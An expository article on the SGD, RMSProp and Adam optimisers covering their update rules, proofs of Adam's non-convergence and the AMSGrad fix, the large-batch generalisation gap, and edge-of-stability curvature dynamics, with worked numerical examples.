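# Adam, RMSProp and SGD: instability, sensitivity to the learning rate, and the large-batch generalisation gap

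## The update rules of SGD, RMSProp and Adam, and four ways training can fail

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), RMSProp and Adam are algorithms for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, and training changes them in small steps until the function does its task well. Adam and its close variant AdamW are the usual choice today. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, count more than 230,000 citations of the original Adam paper and list the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek language models among those trained with Adam. Newer methods that treat each weight matrix as a whole now compete with Adam, though Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, finds none that beats AdamW in every setting.

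The literature describes the failures of SGD, RMSProp and Adam in overlapping terms: Adam "does not converge", training "is unstable", SGD "does not work" on language models, and large batches "generalise badly". These are four separate claims, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others. Understanding why requires the update rules.

### Loss, gradient and batch

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Moving every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the loss. SGD, RMSProp and Adam are called first-order methods because they work from the gradient alone.

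The true loss is an average over the whole dataset, and computing its gradient for every update would take far too much computation. Each update, or step, therefore uses only a batch of B randomly sampled examples. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, so with 50,000 images and B = 250, an epoch takes 200 steps. Image classifiers commonly train for dozens or hundreds of epochs, whereas large language models usually train for about one.

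A batch gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average, and its random error is called the gradient noise. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the covariance of this noise as Σ/B, where B is the batch size and Σ is the covariance of the gradient from one example to the next. This is the usual rule for averaging B independent draws. Going from 32 examples to 512 cuts the variance 16-fold and the typical error 4-fold, but takes 16 times the computation per step. If the batch is drawn without replacement from a finite dataset of D examples, the factor 1/B becomes 1/B − 1/D, which is zero when the batch is the entire dataset. Training on the entire dataset at every step is called full-batch, or deterministic, training.

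### SGD, momentum and schedules

Write θ for a parameter, g for its gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate. Plain SGD is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of past ones:

uₜ = μ uₜ₋₁ + gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η uₜ

A typical μ is 0.9, which makes steps ten times longer when successive gradients agree, because the sum builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times a single gradient. Gradients that flip sign from step to step largely cancel. Some papers multiply gₜ by (1 − μ), which removes the tenfold lengthening, so two papers may report learning rates that differ by a factor of ten for equivalent training runs.

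Training usually follows a schedule that changes the learning rate over the run, typically by lowering it. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trained an image classifier for 100 epochs with a constant rate, a rate that dropped at epochs 30, 60 and 80, and a rate that followed a cosine curve down. The cosine schedule gave clearly the best test error. Lowering the rate reduces the random fluctuations that gradient noise causes in the weights. The error falls at once, but learning is then slower, as Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky note in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning Lecture 6a*.

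### RMSProp

The same lecture is the original source for RMSProp and credits the idea to unpublished work by Tijmen Tieleman. RMSProp addresses the problem that gradients differ greatly in size between weights, which makes it hard to choose one global learning rate. An older rule, rprop, dealt with this by using only the sign of each gradient, which works on full batches but fails on small ones. For example, if a weight's gradient is +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth, the gradients sum to zero and the weight should stay where it is, but rprop moves it nine steps one way and one step back.

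RMSProp divides instead by a number that changes slowly between batches, the root of a running average of squared gradients:

vₜ = β2 vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Hinton's slides set β2 to 0.9, and implementations normally include the small constant ε to prevent division by zero. In the example above, RMSProp mostly corrects rprop's drift. Once the pattern has settled, ten batches move the weight about 0.7η from where it began, compared with 8η for rprop. The remaining drift occurs because the large gradient increases its own divisor, and it shrinks as β2 approaches 1.

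### Adam

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined a running average of gradients with RMSProp's running average of their squares:

mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ
vₜ = β2 vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ), v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Adam's default settings are η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The averages m and v estimate the gradient's first and second moments. Both start at zero, which biases them towards zero. If the gradient's mean square is constant, the expected value of vₜ is that mean square times (1 − β2ᵗ). Bias correction, in the third line, divides out this factor and matters mainly in the first steps. RMSProp has no bias correction, and its versions with momentum apply momentum to the rescaled gradient, whereas Adam averages the gradient before rescaling it.

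Each parameter has its own effective learning rate, η / (√v̂ₜ + ε), which multiplies its averaged gradient and changes at every step. The factor 1 / (√v̂ₜ + ε) is Adam's preconditioner.

AdamW, proposed by Loshchilov and Hutter, shrinks each weight by a small fraction in a separate operation at every step. Earlier implementations added the shrinking term to the gradient, so it also went through Adam's division.

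### One parameter in numbers

Suppose η = 0.001 and a parameter receives the same gradient at every step, either 0.01 or 1.

| | Gradient 0.01 | Gradient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD step | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| SGD step, momentum 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Adam's √v̂ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Adam's effective learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Adam step | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If all gradients are multiplied by 100, SGD's step grows 100-fold, while Adam's stays the same because the factor appears in both m̂ and √v̂ and cancels. A good learning rate for SGD therefore depends on the scale of the gradients, whereas Adam's η roughly sets how far each parameter can move per step.

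Adam's step is close to η only while the gradient is steady. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the first moment shrinks to about 0.05 while the second stays at 1, and Adam moves by roughly η/19. A gradient as small as 10⁻⁸ also reduces the step, to about η/2, because it is the same size as ε.

A sudden change in the gradient matters more, and how much depends on how far back the averages reach. A gradient k steps old carries a weight proportional to βᵏ, which falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1/(1 − β) steps. By that measure, β2 = 0.999 reaches back about 1,000 steps, β2 = 0.95 about 20 and β1 = 0.9 about 10. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the half-life, the number of steps it takes for a gradient's contribution to halve, which is 693 for 0.999 and 13.5 for 0.95. It also converts the half-life into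 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. For β2 = 0.95, the half-life is about 3.5 million tokens with 512 sequences of 512 tokens per batch, but only about 7,000 with one such sequence per batch.

If the gradient stays at 0.01 for several thousand steps, then jumps to 1 and stays there, the first moment catches up within a few dozen steps. With β2 = 0.999 the second moment lags far behind, so Adam's step grows to about 6.5η after a dozen steps and is still above 3η after a hundred. With β2 = 0.95 the step peaks at about 1.1η. Kingma and Ba give 3.2η as the upper limit for their default settings, which is right for a single isolated gradient, but a run of large gradients exceeds it. Large language models are generally trained with the lower β2; Zhang and colleagues list β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek.

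### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope at the current point, and a step of finite length also depends on how fast the slope changes. The simplest case is the parabola L(x) = ½Sx². Its slope is Sx, which rises by S for every unit of x, and S is the curvature. A gradient-descent step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS) xₜ

so each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with S = 20. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8: x jumps to the other side of the minimum each time but ends up nearer. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and x lands further away at every step, as it does whenever the curvature exceeds the stability threshold, 2/η.

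When a loss has many parameters, its curvature differs by direction. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Along each of its eigenvectors, the surface behaves like a separate parabola whose curvature is the corresponding eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If a surface has eigenvalues 20 and 1, a learning rate of 0.09 is close to the limit for the steep direction but closes only 9% of the remaining distance per step along the shallow one. Momentum and per-parameter learning rates are appealing largely because of this mismatch. A network's loss is not a parabola, and its Hessian changes as the weights move, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use a quadratic approximation around each point to predict when gradient descent will start to oscillate.

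Some papers, including the best-known one on large batches, use "sharpness" for other measures, such as how far the loss can rise within a small box around the final weights.

### Four failures

*Non-convergence* is defined by what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. An optimiser converges on a problem if the gradient of the full loss shrinks to zero in that limit; a weaker definition requires only that the weights end up near a point where the gradient is zero. A non-convergence theorem gives a problem on which this fails. Reddi and colleagues proved in 2018 that for any β1 smaller than √β2, there is a problem on which Adam diverges. GPT-3 trained well with settings in that range (β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, so √β2 is about 0.97). SGD with a constant learning rate and noisy gradients also never settles at the minimum. Its weights keep moving around the minimum in a region whose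 size grows with the noise, while the loss curve looks flat and healthy.

A training run shows *instability* when its weights oscillate, its loss spikes, or its values diverge. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01. The sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss rose sharply. The loss then fell again, unevenly, so the run made good progress despite being unstable. Instability can also occur on a simple loss surface. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on ½θ², where gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 2. At learning rates far below that, Adam's loss fell steadily and then spiked.

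*Slow progress* means that the training loss is still too high when the budget of steps, tokens or computing time runs out. Even a smooth run can fail this way. In the same 2021 experiments, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness under the threshold throughout, and 1,000 steps with a larger, unstable one. Most complaints about SGD on language models are about slow progress, and specifically about the Adam–SGD gap, the difference in final training loss between a well-tuned Adam and a well-tuned SGD given the same data. The gap depends on the training conditions. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens and found that the two optimisers reached similar validation loss at very small batch sizes, but that the difference grew with batch size.

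*Poor test performance* means performing badly on data that the network has not trained on. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained a deep convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images with Adam, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Both networks classified 99.99% of the training images correctly. On test images, the small-batch network averaged 89.24% and the large-batch network 87.26% over five runs each, with a spread of about 0.1 points.

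### Two meanings of "generalisation gap"

The term "generalisation gap" is used for two different quantities. The train–test gap is a single model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy (or, in terms of loss, its test loss minus its training loss). In that experiment it is 10.75 points for the small-batch network and 12.73 for the large-batch network. The large-batch gap is the difference in test accuracy between the two networks, which is 1.98 points. Keskar and colleagues use "generalisation gap" for the large-batch gap and set the train–test gap aside as a matter of network design, and Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, follow them.

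The large-batch gap equals the increase in the train–test gap plus any accuracy the large-batch network lost on the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, the second term is zero. For another of Keskar's networks, a fully connected one for speech data, large batches lowered test accuracy by 4.57 points, of which 2.93 came from a wider train–test gap and 1.64 from a worse fit to the training set, though that fit varied a good deal between runs. Part or even all of a large-batch gap can therefore come from slow progress in training. This may happen with language models that see each token once. Every batch is new data, so the train–test gap stays close to zero, and a model trained with large batches that scores worse on the test set has usually also reached a worse training loss.

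## When Adam and RMSProp provably fail to converge

Kingma and Ba's 2014 paper introducing Adam included a proof that it converges on convex problems, those whose loss surface has a single basin. The proof contains an error, and the theorem itself is false for any fixed β2 below 1. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) located the error and built very simple problems on which Adam ends up at the worst available point.

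### Regret and the faulty step

Kingma and Ba's theorem was about regret, a measure from online optimisation. At each step t the optimiser picks a point xₜ, then receives a loss function fₜ (in training, the loss on the next batch) and pays fₜ(xₜ). Its regret after T steps is

R_T = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

which is the total it paid minus the total that the best single fixed point would have paid. If R_T/T shrinks to zero, the optimiser does as well on average as that best point. SGD achieves this on convex problems when its learning rate falls as 1/√t, the gradients are bounded and x stays inside a bounded region. To keep it there, the algorithm moves any point that steps outside back to the edge.

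The proof for Adam adds up how much closer each step brings x to the best point x*, weighting each step by √vₜ/ηₜ, the inverse of the effective learning rate. After some rearranging, the sum consists mostly of terms of the form

(xₜ − x*)² · (√vₜ/ηₜ − √vₜ₋₁/ηₜ₋₁)

Kingma and Ba replaced every squared distance with its largest possible value, after which the differences in the second bracket cancel in sequence. This gives a valid upper bound only if none of the differences is negative, which means the effective learning rate must never rise. SGD with a falling schedule meets this condition, but Adam's effective learning rate rises whenever √v falls proportionally faster than the schedule. With β2 = 0.999 and a 1/√t schedule, a run of near-zero gradients can cause this from step 1,000 onwards.

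### Three slopes

Reddi and colleagues used linear losses and a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx every third step, with C above 2, and −x on the other two steps. If C = 2.1, the losses over one cycle add up to 0.1x, so the best point is x = −1.

With β1 = β2 = 0, Adam divides each gradient by its own absolute value, so every step has length η and only the sign of the gradient matters. This is one cycle from x = 0 with η = 0.1:

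| Gradient | x under Adam | x under SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| −1 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

SGD moves 0.01 per cycle towards the minimum at x = −1, while Adam moves 0.1 per cycle away from it, reaches x = 1 after ten cycles and then moves back and forth between 0.9 and 1. Decaying the learning rate as 1/√t does not help, because the steps within a cycle are still nearly equal in length and the sum of their lengths over time is still unlimited. Adam then converges to x = 1, where the total loss over each three-step cycle is 0.1, compared with −0.1 at x = −1. The average regret therefore tends to 0.2/3, or about 0.067 per step.

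The large gradient determines where the minimum lies, but Adam gives it the largest divisor. Reddi and colleagues worked this example with β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²), which is about 0.18 here. A higher β2 weakens the effect because the second moment then hardly changes within three steps. For higher β2, they made the large gradient rarer, so that the second moment has time to decay before the next one. They proved that for any β1 below √β2, a long enough cycle sends Adam to x = 1. In one simulation the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam got stuck at the wrong end whether the slopes came in a fixed or a random order.

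Changing ε does not fix this, because for every constant ε there is a problem on which Adam has non-zero average regret. Decaying β1 over time, as Kingma and Ba's theorem assumes, does not fix it either while β2 stays a fixed distance below 1. Reddi and colleagues admitted that they had carefully constructed their example to make Adam fail, but they thought the pattern plausible in real training, where some batches produce large, informative gradients but only rarely. They thought the same problem could realistically at least slow convergence.

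### All values of β1 and β2

Nearly every setting in use satisfies β1 < √β2, but a proof from July 2026 shows that this condition is unnecessary. The proof holds for every β1 and β2 below 1 and uses the original three-step cycle with slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, for a small positive δ.

When δ = 0, the three gradients sum to zero, and so do the three values of the first moment once they settle into a repeating pattern. The value just after the large gradient is positive, and the other two are negative. The second moment is also highest just after the large gradient, so the positive value gets the largest divisor. The three updates therefore don't cancel, and x drifts to the right. This does no harm when δ = 0, because every point has the same total loss. But any positive δ makes x = −1 the best point, and the drift changes continuously with δ, so it persists when δ is small and positive. Adam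 then goes to x = 1, and its average regret tends to 2δ/3.

The betas determine how small δ must be, and at common settings it is very small. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, the settled pattern drifts the wrong way only if the large slope is between 2 and about 2.0027. With β2 = 0.999, the upper limit is about 2.00005, and the regret is below 0.00004 per step on a problem whose gradients have sizes 1 and 2. The theorem rules out a guarantee for Adam that holds on every problem, but it gives no reason to expect a large failure on this kind of problem at ordinary settings.

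Adam also fails here when the slopes come in random order. If each slope is 2 + δ with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise, and η falls as 1/√t, Adam still ends at x = 1 with probability 1. A large positive gradient raises both the first and second moments, so when the first moment is high, Adam tends to divide it by a large number.

RMSProp without momentum, the case β1 = 0, fails in the same way. For AdamW, the construction uses the interval from −4 to −2, where shrinking the weight towards zero also pushes it towards the wrong end. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. When the weight is a single number, Muon uses only the sign of the averaged gradient. The signs over a cycle are plus, minus, minus, so Muon makes one net step in the wrong direction per cycle, as Adam does in the table.

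### Fixing the problem before the betas

In each of these proofs, the mathematician picks β1 and β2 and then builds a problem on which they fail, whereas people who train networks start with a problem and then tune the settings. Zhang and colleagues showed that whether Adam converges can depend on this order. On the three-slope problem with a large slope of 2.001, for example, Adam with β1 = 0.9 goes to the wrong end if β2 = 0.95 and to the correct end if β2 = 0.999.

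The two kinds of theorem can be put side by side:

- For every β1 and β2, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- For every problem of a certain class, there is a threshold above which every β2 works, as long as β1 < √β2.

Both can be true, just as every key can fail on some lock while every lock has a key.

The class of problems in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues rests on two assumptions. The training set consists of n batches with losses f₁ to fₙ, and the full loss f is their average. The first assumption is that each batch's gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights move, and that the loss has a lower limit. The other restricts how far the batch gradients can exceed the full gradient:

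Σ ‖∇fᵢ‖² ≤ D₁ ‖∇f‖² + D₀

D₁ and D₀ are constants of the problem. D₀ limits how large the batch gradients can be at a point where the full gradient is zero. If D₀ = 0, every batch gradient is also zero there, as happens when one set of weights fits every batch perfectly. Unlike many earlier proofs, the proof by Zhang and colleagues does not assume that gradients are bounded, which would have ruled out divergence to infinity in advance.

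Fixing these constants limits which problems an adversary can choose. In the three-slope example, the squared batch gradients add up to about 6 while the full gradient is δ/3, so with D₀ = 0 a smaller δ needs a larger D₁. Fixing D₁ therefore sets a minimum δ, and a β2 close enough to 1 then prevents divergence.

The proof works by showing that a high β2 makes the second moment nearly predictable. The divisor is then almost the same whichever batch comes next, so Adam's average update points roughly down the gradient. For a learning rate that falls as 1/√k at step k, the theorem requires

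β2 ≥ 1 − c (1 − β1ⁿ) / n⁵

where c is a constant no larger than 1. It then limits the smallest expected gradient over T steps, on a scale that depends on D₀ and D₁, to a sum of two terms. One is of order log T / ((1 − β2)√T) and disappears as training goes on. The other is of order (1 − β2)√D₀ and does not.

"Converges to a neighbourhood" means that the size of the gradient is guaranteed to fall to a level set by this remaining term, but not below it. Even at that level, the weights may still be far from the minimum if the loss is very flat. The level shrinks as β2 approaches 1 and is zero if D₀ = 0.

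A small example shows why Adam can stop short of the minimum. Suppose three batches have the losses ½x², ½x² and ½(x − 3)². The full loss has its minimum at the mean, x = 1, where the batch gradients are 1, 1 and −2. With β1 = β2 = 0, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so it follows the majority and moves to the median, x = 0. It settles close to 1 only as β2 approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they ran Adam on a convex quadratic with D₀ above zero. Decreasing the learning rate did not bring the gradient to zero, but raising β2 made the remaining gradient smaller.

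### The threshold and the batch size

The number of batches n is the size of the dataset divided by the batch size, so smaller batches raise the threshold for β2. If only one of the n batches produces the gradient that matters, β2 must be high enough for the second-moment estimate to retain that gradient's contribution until that batch is used again.

The formula is much too conservative to use for setting β2. For 50,000 images in batches of 250, n is 200 and n⁵ is 3.2 × 10¹¹, so the guarantee begins only when β2 is within about 3 × 10⁻¹² of 1, which is far closer than anyone sets it in practice. Zhang and colleagues say that the fifth power may be an artefact of their proof. The formula is still useful for predicting that smaller batches need a higher β2, and their experiments support this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, smaller batches needed a higher β2 to reach a low training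 loss with β1 = 0.9. In grid searches over β1 and β2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Adam reached a low training loss for a wide range of β1 when β2 was high, and performed erratically when β2 was low.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduce results from other groups on language models. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β2 was 0.999 at batch sizes of 64 and 128, and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. Practitioners now raise β2 when they shrink the batch. These results agree with the theory but do not locate the threshold, because the experiments measure the loss after a limited number of steps, and a poor β2 could raise that loss by slowing training without preventing convergence.

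A higher β2 is not always better. The limit on the gradient contains the factor 1/(1 − β2), which rises from 20 at β2 = 0.95 to 1,000 at β2 = 0.999. A high β2 can also cause loss spikes.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that some threshold is unavoidable. Their example has one batch with loss (n/2)x² and n − 1 batches with loss −½x². The average loss is x²/(2n), which has its minimum at zero. From any positive x, the first batch pulls x towards zero and the others push it away. When both betas are small, Adam takes roughly one step towards zero for every n − 1 steps away from it, so x grows to infinity even though the learning rate is falling. The region of betas where they can prove divergence grows with n.

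That region is far from the settings people use. One of the proof's conditions can hold only if β1 is below √(1 − β2), which is about 0.22 for β2 = 0.95 and about 0.03 for β2 = 0.999. With the usual β1 of 0.9, β2 would have to be below 0.19. The construction also needs an initial learning rate small enough for the starting point, and gradients that grow without limit as x grows, whereas the three slopes never exceed 3 in size. For a given problem, a common choice such as β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95 usually falls between the region of proven divergence and the region of proven convergence. Zhang and colleagues infer that a boundary lies somewhere in between, but they do not determine its shape.

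### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant of Adam called AMSGrad, which prevents the effective learning rate from rising. It keeps the largest second moment seen so far and divides by the root of that:

v̂ₜ = max(v̂ₜ₋₁, vₜ)

This v̂ is a running maximum, unlike the bias-corrected v̂ in Adam. As long as η does not rise, the effective learning rate cannot rise either, so the step that failed in Kingma and Ba's proof becomes valid. On the three slopes with both betas at zero, v̂ stays at 2.1² from the first step. AMSGrad therefore divides every gradient by 2.1, which makes it SGD with a learning rate of η/2.1, and it drifts towards x = −1 by about 0.048η per cycle.

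The original proof for AMSGrad also had a gap. It lets β1 change from step to step, then replaces each value with the largest one. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) pointed out that this replacement is valid only if every term in the sum is positive. In the problem Reddi and colleagues had used for their simulation, the first two terms have opposite signs. Kingma and Ba's proof has the same gap. Tran and Le posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and twelve days later Reddi and colleagues published a corrected proof with a bound that is worse by a constant factor. The corrected theorem still requires β1 to fall over time, though users normally hold it constant.

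AMSGrad did not replace Adam. Reddi and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it did as well as Adam or better, but few users had run into the problem it solves. In *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, Zhang (2026) points out that the usual betas, both Adam's defaults and those used for large language models, satisfy β1 < √β2 and still train networks well.

AMSGrad also has drawbacks. It stores one more number for every parameter, and a single outlier gradient can permanently lower a parameter's effective learning rate. Suppose that β2 is 0.95 and a parameter receives one gradient 100 times its usual size. The second moment jumps about 500-fold, which cuts the effective learning rate by a factor of about 22. Under Adam the effect has mostly gone after 150 steps. Under AMSGrad it lasts for the rest of the run, and a larger outlier would cut the learning rate further.

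### Learning rates that do not shrink to zero

The convergence theorems for Adam and AMSGrad need a learning rate that falls towards zero. SGD also fails to converge without such a decay, because gradient noise keeps its weights moving. For example, suppose SGD estimates the mean of data with variance σ² by minimising (θ − x)², using a constant learning rate η and batches of B examples. The variance of θ settles at σ²η / ((1 − η)B), which is about 0.11σ² for η = 0.1 and B = 1.

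Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2026), in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that adaptive methods can also fail in this way. On the same kind of quadratic problem, Adam does not converge to any point, fixed or random, unless η²/B tends to zero. Their general result also covers RMSProp and AMSGrad, so the running maximum that fixes the three-slope example does not prevent this failure. They also proved the result for Adam on deep networks with smooth activation functions and a squared-error loss, provided that no set of weights predicts the data perfectly. These failures can be much milder than the one Reddi and colleagues found, because an optimiser that never converges may still stay close to a minimum, and lowering the learning rate to nearly zero removes most of the movement.

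SGD with a constant learning rate can also converge to a maximum. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the batch loss ½xw², where w is the weight and x is random. Let x be 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is then −¼w², which has its maximum at w = 0, so any optimiser should move away from 0. With a learning rate of η = 1, each step of SGD multiplies w by 1 − x, which is either 0 or 3. The first time the factor is 0, w becomes 0 and stays there. The chance that this hasn't happened halves with each step and is 1 in 1,024 after ten steps, so SGD ends at the maximum with probability 1.

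The average value of w grows by half at every step because the rare runs that escape travel so far, so anyone analysing only the average would wrongly conclude that SGD leaves the hill quickly. Full-batch gradient descent does leave it. Ziyin and colleagues showed that AMSGrad can also converge to a local maximum in a similar construction.

The example depends on noise that vanishes at the top of the hill. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that this may happen in deep networks near the point where all weights are zero, but they built their problems as worst cases and do not claim that ordinary training behaves this way. In this example, SGD gets trapped only when the learning rate η is between 0.5 and about 1.28. Below 0.5 it escapes from the hill. Above 1.28 it also moves away, but only because its steps are too long to be stable, and it would leave a genuine minimum just as easily.

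## Curvature and the largest stable learning rate

Convergence theorems usually assume that the learning rate shrinks to zero, but in practice most training steps use a learning rate large enough for the weights to overshoot. The curvature of the loss determines when this overshooting makes training unstable.

### The threshold, with and without momentum

Plain gradient descent diverges on a parabola once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. On a quadratic with many parameters, the same limit applies to the sharpness.

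Averaging the gradients, as Adam does, raises the threshold. Suppose x sits exactly at the threshold and jumps between +1 and −1 forever. The gradient alternates between +λ and −λ, and the first moment settles into alternating between +aλ and −aλ for some number a, with the sign of the newest gradient. Since the previous value had the opposite sign, a = (1 − β1) − β1a, which gives a = (1 − β1)/(1 + β1). A step of length ηaλ must carry x from +1 to −1, so ηaλ = 2 and

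λ = 2(1 + β1) / ((1 − β1)η)

With β1 = 0.9, a is 1/19 and the threshold is 38/η.

To check that larger curvatures really diverge, eliminate the first moment from the update:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β1 − (1 − β1)ηλ) xₜ − β1 xₜ₋₁

The solutions are combinations of powers rᵗ, where r² − (1 + β1 − (1 − β1)ηλ) r + β1 = 0. The two roots multiply to β1, which is below 1. As λ grows from zero, both stay below 1 in magnitude until one reaches −1 at the curvature above. For larger λ, x grows geometrically. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran this form of momentum on ½x² with β1 = 0.9, and it diverged at learning rates above 38.

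Once the curvature exceeds the stability threshold, the error grows faster with momentum than without it. At 10% above each method's own threshold, plain gradient descent multiplies the error by 1.2 per step, and momentum with β1 = 0.9 multiplies it by about 1.77. After ten steps, the error has grown about 6-fold without momentum and about 300-fold with it.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

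A network's curvature changes during training, so a learning rate that is stable at the start may not stay stable. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent at η = 2/600, where the stability threshold 2/η is 600. The sharpness never got that high, but apart from a brief dip at the start it rose throughout the run, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness dropped again at the very end, because that loss flattens out once the network assigns high probability to the right answers. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It still has no general explanation.

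At larger learning rates the sharpness reaches 2/η and then hovers there or slightly above, while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found it in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, in a Transformer trained on text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the stability threshold is higher, and the sharpness levelled off at that higher value.

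Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with batch normalisation in steps small enough to prevent instability, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay under the threshold of 2/η for the whole run, gradient descent would need η below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps. At any learning rate between about 0.0009 and 0.32, training this network starts out stable and the sharpness reaches the threshold later, so the largest stable learning rate depends on when one measures it.

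Instability holds the sharpness down, as Cohen and colleagues showed by cutting the learning rate mid-run. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness hovered at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at 300, the new edge of stability, so sharper regions had been reachable before the cut but were unstable at the higher rate.

Textbook advice is to set η to 1/λ, half the stability limit, and to lower it as the sharpness λ rises. Cohen and colleagues tried this, and it did clearly worse than a constant η set from the sharpness at the start of training. The constant rate often raised the loss on individual steps, but its longer steps more than made up for these increases.

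### How oscillation lowers curvature

On a parabola, a curvature above the threshold means divergence. A network can recover because its curvature varies from place to place, and oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter places. Take a loss with two parameters:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.02y

Along x this is a valley with curvature y. The second term lowers the loss as y rises, which stands in for progressive sharpening. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and gradient descent gives

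xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1yₜ) xₜ
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.1 (0.02 − ½xₜ²)

While x is close to zero, y climbs by 0.002 per step. Once y passes 20, each step takes x across the valley and slightly further from the centre. When x is more than 0.2 from the centre, ½x² exceeds 0.02 and y starts to fall. Soon y is below 20, the jumps shrink, and y climbs again. Starting from x = 0.05 and y = 20, the first cycle takes a few hundred steps, during which x gets about 0.4 from the centre and y stays between about 19.8 and 20.2.

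*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that the same thing happens on smooth losses in general. Let S be the sharpness and ∇S its gradient. When the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, the loss gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S. This term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so it doesn't cancel as the weights jump back and forth, and every step moves them a little towards lower sharpness. The usual second-order approximation of the loss leaves this term out, which is why it predicts divergence.

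Damian and colleagues concluded that gradient descent at the edge behaves almost as if it were minimising the loss under the constraint that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. It avoids movement that would raise the sharpness and keeps making progress in the other directions. Their proof covers the case where one eigenvalue is at the threshold and the next is clearly below it, but in real networks several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built one simple function that shows the behaviour and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

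### The preconditioned Hessian

RMSProp and Adam divide each parameter's update by p = √v + ε (√v̂ + ε with bias correction). For a single parameter, RMSProp multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ/p at each step, so stability depends on λ/p instead of λ. If a parameter has curvature λ = 100 and p = 0.001, then λ/p = 100,000, and RMSProp is stable up to η = 0.00002 and Adam with β1 = 0.9 up to η = 0.00038.

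With many parameters, the trick is to change units. If each parameter is measured in units that stretch it by the square root of its own p, the division disappears and the update becomes ordinary gradient descent on a stretched loss surface. The Hessian of that surface is

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

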